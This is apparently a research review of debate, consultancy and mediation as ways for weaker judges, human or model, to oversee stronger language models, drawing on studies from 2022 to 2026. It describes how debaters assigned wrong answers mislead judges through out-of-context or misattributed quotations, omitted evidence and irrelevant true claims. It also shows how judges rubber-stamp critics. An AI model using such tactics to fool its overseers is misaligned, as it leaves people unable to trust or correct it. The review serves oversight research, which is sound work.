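Many of the later experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Experimenters keep two of the four answers to each question, the right one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting. The debaters read the story, but in the strictest version the judge sees only the question, the two answers, the debaters' arguments and the passages they quote. Obscure fiction suits these experiments because judges can't answer the questions from general knowledge.

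The earliest studies found no benefit. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers, who produced 2,944 short arguments, half of them for wrong answers. Each argument came with one to three extracts from the story. The 194 judges, recruited online, all had 90 seconds per question to search the story and answer. Some also saw the extracts, and others saw both the extracts and the arguments. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent, by the kind of reader who had found the wrong answer tempting.

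| What judges saw besides the story | Tempting to hurried and careful readers | To hurried readers only | To careful readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.0 | 70.2 | 62.5 |
| Extracts | 73.3 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
| Extracts and arguments | 71.7 | 71.2 | 67.7 |

The extracts helped judges, even though writers paid to persuade had chosen them. Adding the arguments did not help further and may have done some harm. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had distrusted and ignored the arguments, which made no clear difference to their accuracy. But judges responded to the number of extracts as well as their content. When judges also saw the arguments, each additional extract attached to an answer made them about four percentage points more likely to choose it.

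These writers worked independently and did not rebut each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges, who again had access to the story, up to five minutes per judgment. After reading both rounds, judges were right 72.2 percent of the time, wrong 20.7 percent, and abstained on the rest. Judges who saw only the extracts were right 74.8 percent of the time and wrong 17.5 percent. The difference was not statistically significant. Poor writing does not seem to explain the result, since the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

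### Hiding the story completely

Michael and colleagues didn't let judges read the story but let them question the debaters, and got a better result. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as judges and debaters in 2023, and GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in some sessions. Judges were right after 84 percent of 154 debates between people, compared with 74 percent of 96 consultancies with people (p = 0.04). The researchers estimate that someone who could read the story would have been right about 92.5 percent of the time.

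With GPT-4, judges were right 78 percent of the time in debate and 80 percent in consultancy, not a significant difference. As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74 percent when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60 percent of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarises the work of this period as showing that judges do worse in consultancy than in debate. That is true here when humans do the arguing, but not when GPT-4 does.

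The human consultants revealed more of the story than the human debaters (5.8 percent against 3.5 percent) and took longer, averaging 4.0 rounds against 2.7. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants had to quote more because judges could not trust their claims without quotes. In a debate, a debater has less need to quote when the opponent does not refute a claim.

Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely in debates than in consultancies. The average gap between the two was 11 percentage points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies. But when judges reported at least 95 percent confidence in human debates, they were right only 88 percent of the time. The scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A judge who gave each answer 50 percent and stopped at once would have scored −1. The average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies,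 so judges in human consultancies scored worse on average than if they had stopped at once without choosing a side, even though they were right 74 percent of the time.

The comparison has weaknesses. The experimenters introduced consultancy in June, four months after the debates had begun, and the group of participants changed in that time. Some people also judged many sessions, so the results are not fully independent. With p = 0.04, this would be fairly weak evidence for debate on its own, but others have found the same thing.

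### Language models as debaters

Support came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, in which Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models for all the debating. Their main human experiment collected 953 judgments from 21 people on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo argued for three rounds, with 150 words per speech in debate and 300 in consultancy. The table compares the results with those of Michael and colleagues.

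| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reader with the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | people | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | people | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

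People who judged finished transcripts did significantly better with debate than with consultancy (p = 0.001). The 60 percent baseline is less certain because it comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions. The researchers couldn't give the same people the same questions twice, so they used different sets, some of which may have been easier than others. In their preliminary experiments with GPT-4 models, however, human accuracy in debate stayed between 86 and 92 percent when the prompt, speech length and question set changed.

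These results also help explain why Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate. Michael and colleagues point to three differences in their design: debates could run longer, judges could ask questions, and judges could not read the story. Khan and colleagues found that letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy, and that model judges did best after only one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which trained debaters on the same dataset, likewise found that one turn worked as well as two. The most likely explanation is therefore that the story was hidden. Parrish's judges could look for the answer in the story themselves, so they needed less from the debaters.

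The people who judged debates for Khan and colleagues tended to be underconfident, and their confidence helped show which verdicts to keep. Keeping only verdicts with at least 75 percent confidence retained 65 percent of the questions, and 94 percent of those verdicts were right. The model judges were overconfident. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict merely because the two answers had swapped places, yet stayed more than 98 percent confident. Developers who want to discard doubtful verdicts therefore can't assume that a model's stated confidence is accurate.

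### What verified quotations can and cannot do

When software confirms that a debater's quotation appears in the story, the judge can treat the quotation as evidence rather than testimony. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debaters tagged their quotations. The software searched the story for the same string of words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked each quotation as verified or unverified.

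Marking quotations as verified or unverified helps only if the judge takes the marks into account. Under the first instructions that Khan and colleagues tried, model judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones, since changing the marks on existing debates didn't change the judges' accuracy. After the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress the difference, marking the wrong side's quotations as unverified raised accuracy, and doing the same to the right side's quotations lowered it. The judge was now relying on the software that checks the quotations, which is reasonable only because a text search is much harder to corrupt than a debater.

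Khan's group also tried removing parts of the speeches. Model judges did worst when debaters could only argue, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. They did best when debaters could only quote, and scored in between with the normal mixture. Parrish's judges had also scored highest with extracts and no arguments. In both studies, the arguments seem to have let the wrong side explain away what the extracts showed. The researchers kept the arguments anyway, because people find them more natural to read and real uses of language models include them.

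A true quotation can mislead out of context. In one published debate, the question was what Teena, a story character, did on a hike with her friend Eddie. The debater with the wrong answer said Eddie taught her about isotopes and quoted his explanation word for word. The opponent quoted a line in which Teena's mother asks Eddie to explain isotopes, and pointed out that this conversation took place over dinner, after the hike. The judge chose the right answer with 85 percent confidence.

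Correction fails if the honest debater quotes the wrong line. In another story, two visitors from other planets meet in Tangier. Paul is looking for meat, and the narrator is scouting for tourists who enjoy watching wars. The debater with the wrong answer quoted the narrator's speech about tourists and attributed it to Paul. In the story's next sentence, Paul frowns at what he has just heard, and quoting that sentence would probably have settled who made the speech. Instead, the honest debater repeated Paul's line about meat in every round. The judge narrowly chose the wrong answer, partly because the speech about tourists was highlighted as genuine. The highlighting showed that someone in the story said those words, but the judge also accepted the debater's claim about who said them.

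A consultant with no opponent can easily leave out evidence. One consultant had to argue that a man named Haron Gorka was unknown in a small town because he was using a false name. It accurately quoted the post office worker and the police but never mentioned a passage about centuries of travel between the stars. When the judge asked directly whether Gorka might be an interstellar visitor, the consultant replied that the townspeople knew of no such visitor, and the judge leaned towards the wrong answer.

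Khan and colleagues read every case in which a human judge chose the wrong answer, and two failures were typical. In 74 percent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In 67 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater arguing for the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. In about a quarter of those debates, the right answer was also hard to demonstrate with quotations. A quotation tool stops speakers from inventing quotations, but the judge still depends on an able opponent to supply what a dishonest speaker leaves out.

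A judge can sometimes learn from a missing quotation. One consultant claimed that a senator had told off a character called Conners. The judge asked for the passage, then asked whether the confrontation took place in the story, and was told that it was implied. She rejected the claim with 85 percent confidence, and she was right. The same inference applies to the critic who objects to a program but offers no failing input. It worked here because a consultant that had read the story would almost certainly have quoted such a passage if it existed. It would not have worked on Gorka's consultant, which claimed that the story gave no sign of a visitor from space. No quotation can prove that something is absent from a story, though an opponent can refute the claim by quoting a passage where it appears.

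### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues also tested how more persuasive debaters affect the judge. Instead of training the debaters, they had a model write several versions of each speech, up to 32 in some cases, and a copy of the judge model that had not seen the story picked the one most likely to win its vote. In some variants, another model also suggested improvements. None of this requires knowing the right answer, so it is a mild form of rewarding debaters for the judge's verdict.

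Selecting the best of 16 versions of each argument let GPT-3.5-Turbo beat its unselected self in 77 percent of debates. The researchers entered 20 debaters, built from several models with different amounts of selection, in a tournament and rated them with the Elo system from chess. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The judge tended to be more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Debaters did better when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive.

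Human judges showed a similar pattern. They were more accurate when they judged debates by the main debater, GPT-4-Turbo using the best of 16 versions of each argument (rated 141), than debates by Claude 2.1 (rated 79) or GPT-3.5-Turbo (rated −60). The 201-point gap between the main debater and GPT-3.5-Turbo means the main debater should win about 76 percent of the time before a model judge. Yet people did about equally well with the two weaker debaters, whose ratings were 139 points apart. The researchers infer that people and models differ in what persuades them, which is a reason for caution about using a model in place of human judges.

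In consultancy, unlike in debate, the model judge became less accurate as consultants won more often, because selection helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. With the best of 16 versions, the judge's accuracy was 54 percent in consultancy and 76 percent in debate.

Part of this contrast follows from arithmetic. Suppose a consultant wins 80 percent of the time overall, and half its assigned answers are right. Even if the judge always believes the consultant when it is right, she must also believe it 60 percent of the time when it is wrong, so her accuracy can't exceed 70 percent. For any win rate w of at least one half, the same reasoning limits her accuracy to 1.5 − w. Debate has no such limit, because one side's win is the other side's loss, and two very persuasive debaters may still leave the judge right every time. Judge accuracy in consultancy was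 therefore bound to fall once consultants won often enough, so the debate result is more informative because arithmetic did not determine it.

Michael and colleagues found the same trend when skilled people argued in place of GPT-4. Judges' accuracy rose from 78 to 84 percent in debate and fell from 80 to 74 percent in consultancy, although neither change was statistically significant.

There are reasons to be cautious about the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. The underlying model had the most influence on a debater's rating, and a more capable model is probably better at finding relevant passages as well as at persuading. The judge was also told to trust only verified quotations, and debaters whose arguments were more heavily selected for persuasiveness used more of them. Selecting for persuasiveness therefore partly meant selecting for good evidence, and the correct side usually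 had more of it. Debaters would not have the same incentive to find good evidence if the judge couldn't check it.

Khan and colleagues had also corrected for some of the judge's weaknesses in advance. The model judge preferred longer speeches, and ratings rose when debaters wrote 200 or 300 words instead of 100. The researchers knew about this bias, so they could correct for it by setting strict word limits. Without the limits, selection would probably have rewarded length as well as quality. Selection from 16 speeches also can't find a trick that the model would hardly ever try, whereas training can make a rare trick common once it has been rewarded.

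Finally, the models' honesty training may have helped the judge. Debaters with the wrong answer often conceded, even when instructed not to, which revealed the right answer to the judge. The researchers adjusted the prompts to make concessions rarer and ranked debaters by how often they won, so that conceding could not improve a debater's ranking. They note that debate may work less well with models that are willing to deceive.

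### Knowing more and thinking better

These experiments show fairly convincingly that debate can give a judge information from a source the judge cannot see. With debate, people who had read only a few short passages of a story were almost as accurate as people who had read all of it. On a larger set of 400 questions, debate closed about 60 percent of the gap between a model judge with no help and the same judge with the story.

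A judge model that scores 92.5 percent when given the story can already do the reasoning, so without the story it lacks only access. A supervisor of a much more capable system may also lack the reasoning ability, which this design does not test. Carro and colleagues cite a similar objection from 2024, that verified quotations and privileged access to the text limit how fully QuALITY experiments can test the advantages that theory predicts for debate. Khan and colleagues found no general benefit from debate in their own trials without hidden information.

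Where debaters can quote the hidden text, the judge can decide on the quality of the extracts as well as the arguments. In the two studies that separated extracts from arguments, judges did best with extracts alone. This suggests that much of debate's value in these experiments came from having two motivated readers search the story for the judge. Some later researchers give the arguments more credit. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which uses the same dataset, says that hiding the text forces the judge to decide "solely based on the quality of the arguments".

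Khan and colleagues expect useful debates to need some equivalent of the quotation tool, such as experimental data in physics or simulators in mathematics. They point out that without one, a debater could make up a different story in which its answer is right, and the judge could not tell. But some of a capable model's knowledge, like the expert intuition Michael and colleagues mention, may have no source to quote.

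## Experiments in which the judge sees the whole problem

When the judge can read the whole problem, debaters can help only by pointing out something it missed or by reasoning better than it does. Debate has helped judges less reliably in these experiments than in those where debaters quoted from a story the judge couldn't read, and some judges have not benefited at all.

### Nine sets of questions in 2024

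In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested debates in which the judge saw the whole problem and debates in which it didn't. They took 128 two-answer questions from each of nine datasets. Three datasets came with articles that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which ranged from mathematics and logic to graduate-level science and questions about images, the judge saw everything. The debaters were both Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5.

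With the articles hidden, debate beat direct question answering for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest. On the five text datasets with nothing hidden, only GPT-3.5 did significantly better after a debate, and its gain was small (p = 0.037). Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did better without a debate. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the informative cases, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters.

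Telling the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges who worked through the question themselves then disregarded better reasoning from the debaters. If so, these judges did better when they relied less on their own reasoning. The researchers also suggest that the judges had little practice at judging debates, because developers mostly train and test models on answering questions.

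The same study examined debaters who argue for the answer they believe. It used the existing debates in which a debater's assigned answer matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly, and selected consultancies the same way. In these consultancies, judges accepted wrong answers about as readily as right ones. In the debates, judges rejected far more of the wrong answers than in the consultancies, but also accepted slightly fewer of the right ones.

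On questions with nothing hidden from the judge, these two effects roughly cancelled out, and judges were about equally accurate in debate and consultancy. If the model chooses the right answer on 84 percent of questions, a judge that accepts one percentage point fewer of the right answers has to reject about five points more of the wrong ones to be equally accurate. But equally accurate judges can differ greatly in which answers they accept. In a made-up example, a judge in consultancy accepts 95 percent of right answers and 90 percent of wrong ones, while a judge in debate accepts 85 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. Both are right about 81 percent of the time, but only the debate judge would be much use for training, because the consultancy judge rewards the model almost as often for wrong answers as for right ones.

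The opponent in these debates always disagreed, so the judge could learn nothing from the fact that it did.

### A critic that may agree

In May 2026 Elasky and colleagues returned to the question with much stronger models and let the critic choose its stance. They compared the full debate, which has two rounds of speeches, with three shorter formats. In the first, the judge sees only the proposer's answer. In the second, a form of consultancy, the proposer also defends the answer but there is no critic. In the third, the judge sees the answer and the critic's opening stance, but no speeches.

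The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that links the grids in each pair and apply it to a new input. Working alone, the debaters could solve 60 to 74 percent of their tasks and the judges could solve 12 to 65 percent. Every judge came from the same family of models as its debaters.

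Elasky and colleagues score judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for accepting everything. A judge makes two kinds of verdict, "correct" and "incorrect". The F1 score for each is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 74 answers out of 100 are right. A judge that accepts all of them is 74 percent accurate. Its F1 is 148/174, or 0.85, for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.43. A judge that accepts 66 of the right answers and rejects 18 of the wrong ones is 84 percent accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.79.

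*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added three pairings on competition mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in each format. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss names give the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
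| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

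On code and puzzles, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for the first three pairings and made no significant difference for the next two. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were so few puzzles. For Opus, the 95 percent interval runs from 6 to 26 points. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong answers more often. With the larger Qwen models, the judge wrongly accepted an answer in 16.0 percent of consultancies and 8.7 percent of debates, but wrongly rejected answers about as often in both.

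A reader of the June post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate just because judges accept fewer answers after hearing a critic. Elasky and colleagues checked this for the larger Qwen models on code. A judge that guessed at random but accepted answers as often as the real one would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, so the different acceptance rates explain only about one point of the gain. Accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points for this pairing on code and by about 11 points for each pairing on puzzles.

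The mathematics results are weaker evidence for debate than they appear. With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6 points, but the judge did as well seeing only the answer as it did with debate. The proposer's defence had misled the judge in consultancy, and adding a critic only offset this effect. Debate beat the answer alone by 5 points with the larger Qwen models but did 5 points worse with the smaller ones. In May the researchers had called mathematics a poor testing ground, because a benchmark that grades only the final answer can mark a solution right when its reasoning is wrong. In one of their trial debates, the final answer was correct, but the critic had approved the central step of the argument without checking it.

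The same reader objected, more basically, that this is a grader with extra steps rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agree that it is not adversarial, since the proposer sincerely tries to solve the problem and the critic may agree with the proposer. The experiments therefore mainly test whether a weak judge can use help that is sincere but sometimes mistaken. They give less evidence about whether the judge can resist a debater trying to deceive it.

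### How far the gain depends on the judge

The judge's instructions made a large difference. The judge was originally told to distrust the proposer's defence and to produce a failing input before rejecting a program. Elasky and colleagues rejudged the larger Qwen debates on code without those instructions, and also with a stronger judge, the 122B model that played the debaters.

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Full debate | Gain in points |
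|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

About half of debate's apparent gain arose because the original instructions had made the weaker judge worse in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate of the gain. But the simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's score in all four formats.

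The demand for a failing input seems to have led the judge to invent some. In one debate, both debaters correctly said that a program worked. The judge, which had been instructed to check for itself, rejected the program, saying that a line would overwrite the last item of a list whenever a certain variable was −1, but the line just above checks that the variable is not −1. The judge also traced one of the problem's examples twice and got two different outputs, both wrong.

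The closer the judge is to the debaters in ability, the less it needs their help. A very wide gap in ability causes a different problem, as Gemma 7B's results suggest. *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, studied such gaps in four games in which weaker models oversee stronger ones: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors in code, and war games. Elasky and colleagues report that, for the same gap in Elo rating, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but that success fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

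### Two conditions for a useful critic

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them as testimony. It isn't enough for debaters to be better at checking answers than at producing them. This was true of all the debaters on code and puzzles, including those in the two pairings that gained nothing.

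For the second condition, Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' written verdicts and recorded whether each judge had done its own work, for example by tracing the code or working out the puzzle's rule. The last two columns of the table show how often judges had done so when their verdicts were correct, in the two formats without a critic and the two with one. The other columns show accuracy, calculated from the published counts of right and wrong verdicts. All figures are percentages.

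| Debaters / judge | Judge, answer only | Critic's stance | Judge, full debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, puzzles | 75.8 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 78–88 | 91–100 |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, puzzles | 63.0 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 98–100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 78.3 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 94–99 | 97–98 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 83.3 | 79.8 | 83.1 | 67–82 | 16–31 |
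| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 74.9 | 76.4 | 77.6 | 61–67 | 25–53 |

In the first three pairings, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge alone, and the judge nearly always checked. In the last two, the critic offered little or no advantage, and the judge checked much less often with a critic than without one.

### A judge that used the critic's lead

Elasky and colleagues print two successful debates in full. One is the debate about a tree-building program, in which the judge overruled both debaters. The other is about a puzzle, with Opus 4.6 as both debaters and Opus 4.5 as the judge. The puzzle gave five examples, and in each the output was a 20 by 20 grid that contained the smaller input grid somewhere inside a winding pattern. The new input was 10 by 10. The proposer's answer had one copy of this input in the top left corner and another in the bottom right.

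The critic noticed the second copy and that the example with an input of the same size had no such copy. But it dropped the objection because another example had its input in the bottom right and the critic could not say what the correct grid would be. It said it agreed with the proposer.

The critic's opening included its working, so the judge could read the objection the critic had abandoned. The judge pursued that objection, concluded that the input appears exactly once in every example output, and ruled against both debaters with 70 percent confidence. The ruling was correct, since 165 of the proposer's 400 cells were wrong. The judge's written check covered only two of the five examples, so it had good reason to doubt the proposer's answer but no proof that it was wrong. In a consultancy on the same puzzle, the judge had accepted the proposer's description of the pattern and checked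 only that the copied rows matched the input.

In both of the printed debates that succeeded, the critic had agreed with a wrong answer, so a judge that adopted the critic's conclusion would have been wrong both times. A judge can therefore sometimes use a debater's evidence and still reject the debater's conclusion, but we can't tell from two chosen examples how often this happens.

### A judge that checked the wrong claim

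The failure shown in the paper comes from the gpt-oss pairing. The problem asks how many points on an infinite grid one must block so that no path of unit steps connects a point within distance n of the origin to a point farther away. The published examples give 4 for n = 1, 8 for n = 2 and 16 for n = 3. The proposer's program prints 1 for n = 0, and otherwise four times the smallest power of two that is at least n. This matches all the examples but fails for n = 4, where it prints 16 and the right answer is 20. There are 20 pairs of neighbouring points, with no point in common, that have one point within distance 4 of the origin and one farther away, and each pair needs a block.

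The critic was right to disagree, but the reason it gave was false. It said that the program prints 4n and therefore gives 12 for n = 3. The proposer pointed out that the program does not print 4n. The critic then repeated its claim, and even accepted the proposer's formula as the correct answer to the problem.

The judge read the code, saw that the critic had misdescribed it, and accepted the program with 99 percent confidence. It made a table comparing the program's output with the expected output for each input. The problem gives no answer for n = 10, so the judge took the expected output from the proposer's formula, which meant the program was bound to pass that test.

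Elasky and colleagues say that the judge ignored a correct counterexample here. They write that the program has no special case for n = 0, but the program printed in the record has one and gives the right output for that input. The judge checked the critic's claim and was right to reject it. Its mistake was to treat the proposer's formula as established.

Deferring to the critic would have produced the right verdict here. Across all the debates in this pairing, the critic objected to wrong answers in 15.1 percent of cases and to right answers in 3.0 percent, so about 83 percent of its objections were to wrong answers. A false reason should make the judge trust an objection less, but it does not show that the answer is right, because the critic may have detected a problem that it could not locate.

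This debate also suggests another reason why the gpt-oss judge rarely checked. The critic's opening was only the word "disagree", while the Qwen and Opus critics in the printed successes had opened with long analyses. If openings without reasons were common in this pairing, the judge often had nothing from the critic to check before the speeches began.

### Checking or copying

There are only five pairings on code and puzzles. Both conditions hold in three of them and neither holds in the other two, so the results can't show whether both are necessary. A judge that copied a critic who is right 91 percent of the time would be just as accurate without checking anything.

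The scores are close to what copying the critic would produce. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 with a critic present was within 3 points of the critic's own. The larger Qwen judge would have been slightly more accurate if it had copied the critic every time (89.4 percent instead of 87.9). Replacing that judge with a stronger one, or changing its instructions, barely changed the score in debate, as one would expect if the verdict came mostly from the critic.

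Elasky and colleagues seem to have moved towards this view by June. They wrote that much of debate's performance probably comes from the critic's greater ability to classify answers, and that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping". On code, the judge's recall, the share of cases it classified correctly, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when it was wrong for the larger Qwen models, and from 0.903 to 0.564 for gpt-oss. They warned against comparing the pairings, because a better critic makes its mistakes on harder questions. Harder questions could also explain part of the fall within each pairing, since a judge working alone would do worse on them too.

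The checking rates are also less informative than they look. They describe what judges wrote, and a judge may decide first and write a supporting trace afterwards. One model did all the labelling, and no person had checked a sample of its labels. Each rate for a code pairing in a given format is based on 51 to 89 verdicts, so it is uncertain by 10 to 13 points. That uncertainty is too small to explain the fall in the gpt-oss judge's checking rate, from 67 percent when it saw only the answer to 16 percent when it also saw the critic's opening. Its accuracy fell only from 83.3 to 82.0 percent, so either the critic's help made up for the lost checking or the checking had added little.

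A better test would separate the two conditions by pairing a judge that seldom checks with a critic much better than itself. If debate still helped, the critic's skill would be enough to explain the benefit. Another test would secretly reverse some of a good critic's stances and supply plausible reasons for them. A judge that checks the reasons should lose some accuracy on those cases, while one that copies the critic would get nearly all of them wrong.

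When a fixed and sincere critic is used to label answers, it may not matter much whether the judge follows the critic's arguments or copies its stance. Developers can measure the critic's accuracy on a sample with known answers, as Elasky and colleagues recommend, and use debate only where the critic is more accurate than the judge. If copying explains the gain, however, they could drop the judge and use the critic's stance directly, since a judge helps only by catching the critic's mistakes.

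Those mistakes differ between tasks. Elasky and colleagues found that critics objected to a right answer in fewer than 2 percent of debates on puzzles and in 3 to 11 percent of debates on code, where they had usually traced the program incorrectly. A judge can check a false claim about a puzzle against several worked examples, but a false trace of a program looks plausible to a judge that does not run the program. Judges that wrongly accepted an answer had usually checked too little, for example by rerunning the proposer's own examples, while those that wrongly rejected one had usually done plenty of work but made errors in it.

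### Why rebuttals made no difference

The speeches after the critic's opening hardly affected the verdicts. In the three successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Kenton and colleagues had found in 2024 that cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference either.

Later speeches add little under this protocol, because the judge has already seen the answer and the critic's assessment, and neither debater may change position. In one debate, the critic claimed that a cell in the proposer's grid contained a 7 when it contained a 6. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated its claim. This exchange adds nothing for a judge that can check the row itself.

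Rebuttals did change the smallest judge's verdicts on code. They turned 104 of Qwen3-4B's rejections into acceptances and 28 of its acceptances into rejections, but its error rate hardly changed. Speeches from the proposer alone had mixed effects on puzzles. With Gemini, they cut wrongful rejections from 10.8 to 0.8 percent of all verdicts but raised wrongful acceptances from 13.3 to 18.3 percent.

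A single critique also used less text than a full debate. For the larger Qwen models on code, it took about 31,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per problem, against 60,000 for the debate. A second independent consultant, which added text from the proposer's side instead of criticism, did not significantly improve the judge's score with the larger Qwen models and lowered it with the smaller ones. These results do not show whether rebuttals are useful in training, where a critic may learn to make false objections that need answering.

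### When a little checking makes things worse

The gpt-oss judge checked one claim correctly and drew the wrong conclusion. A small experiment in 2026 deliberately produced the same kind of error, again with debaters who knew more than the judge. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented continents. Both had a page of facts about the continent, and one had to defend a wrong answer. The judge couldn't read the page but could ask another model whether the page supported a particular assertion. The table shows how often the debater with the wrong answer won.

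| Judge | No checks allowed | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the figure for 20 checks, which comes from 39. Allowing the larger judge one check raised its wrong verdicts from about 6 to about 28.

About 60 percent of the larger judge's new errors began with a misleading answer from the checking model. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the government had paid and did not mention any dispute. The checker was supposed to reply "not addressed" in such cases but replied "no", and the judge held this against the honest debater. In about 80 percent of the smaller judge's new errors, the judge picked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest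 debater, learned that it was true, and concluded that this debater had the better case.

The larger judge was right 98 percent of the time with no checks, which left almost no room for improvement. That accuracy also suggests that these debaters were bad at defending wrong answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to better debaters. The second mistake could easily become worse with better debaters, because a debater that expects a judge to check only one or two statements can fill its speech with true statements that don't matter.

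### Letting the experts settle it

Some researchers think judges of this kind should not have to decide between opposing experts. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow from human mediation. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, both state how confident they are and either keep their answer or adopt the other's. The judge steps in after they agree or after five turns.

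The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two models had given different answers, one of them correct. The two pairs of experts were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives average accuracy over all combinations of experts, judges and datasets.

| Method | Accuracy |
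|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Both experts argue separately | 57.0% |
| Mediation | 62.1% |
| Always taking the answer of the better expert in each pair | 64.6% |

Debate did badly in this experiment, where a judge choosing at random between the two experts' answers would have been right half the time. On average, reading the experts' separate arguments helped the judge more than reading their debate. The questions were hard ones on which strong models naturally disagreed, so they may be closer to debate's intended use than questions with a wrong answer chosen by the experimenter.

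Mediation did better, but the judge contributed little to the result. The experts reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The method's accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on which expert conceded. A supervisor who knew from past results that Claude and Kimi were the better experts could have scored slightly higher by skipping the discussion and using their answers.

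Jiang and colleagues describe the method as largely insensitive to the judge and see this as an advantage when the judge is weak. They assume that the experts follow instructions and reason reliably, and acknowledge that a dishonest model could defeat both mediation and debate. They also warn of "agreement traps", in which the experts settle on the wrong answer.

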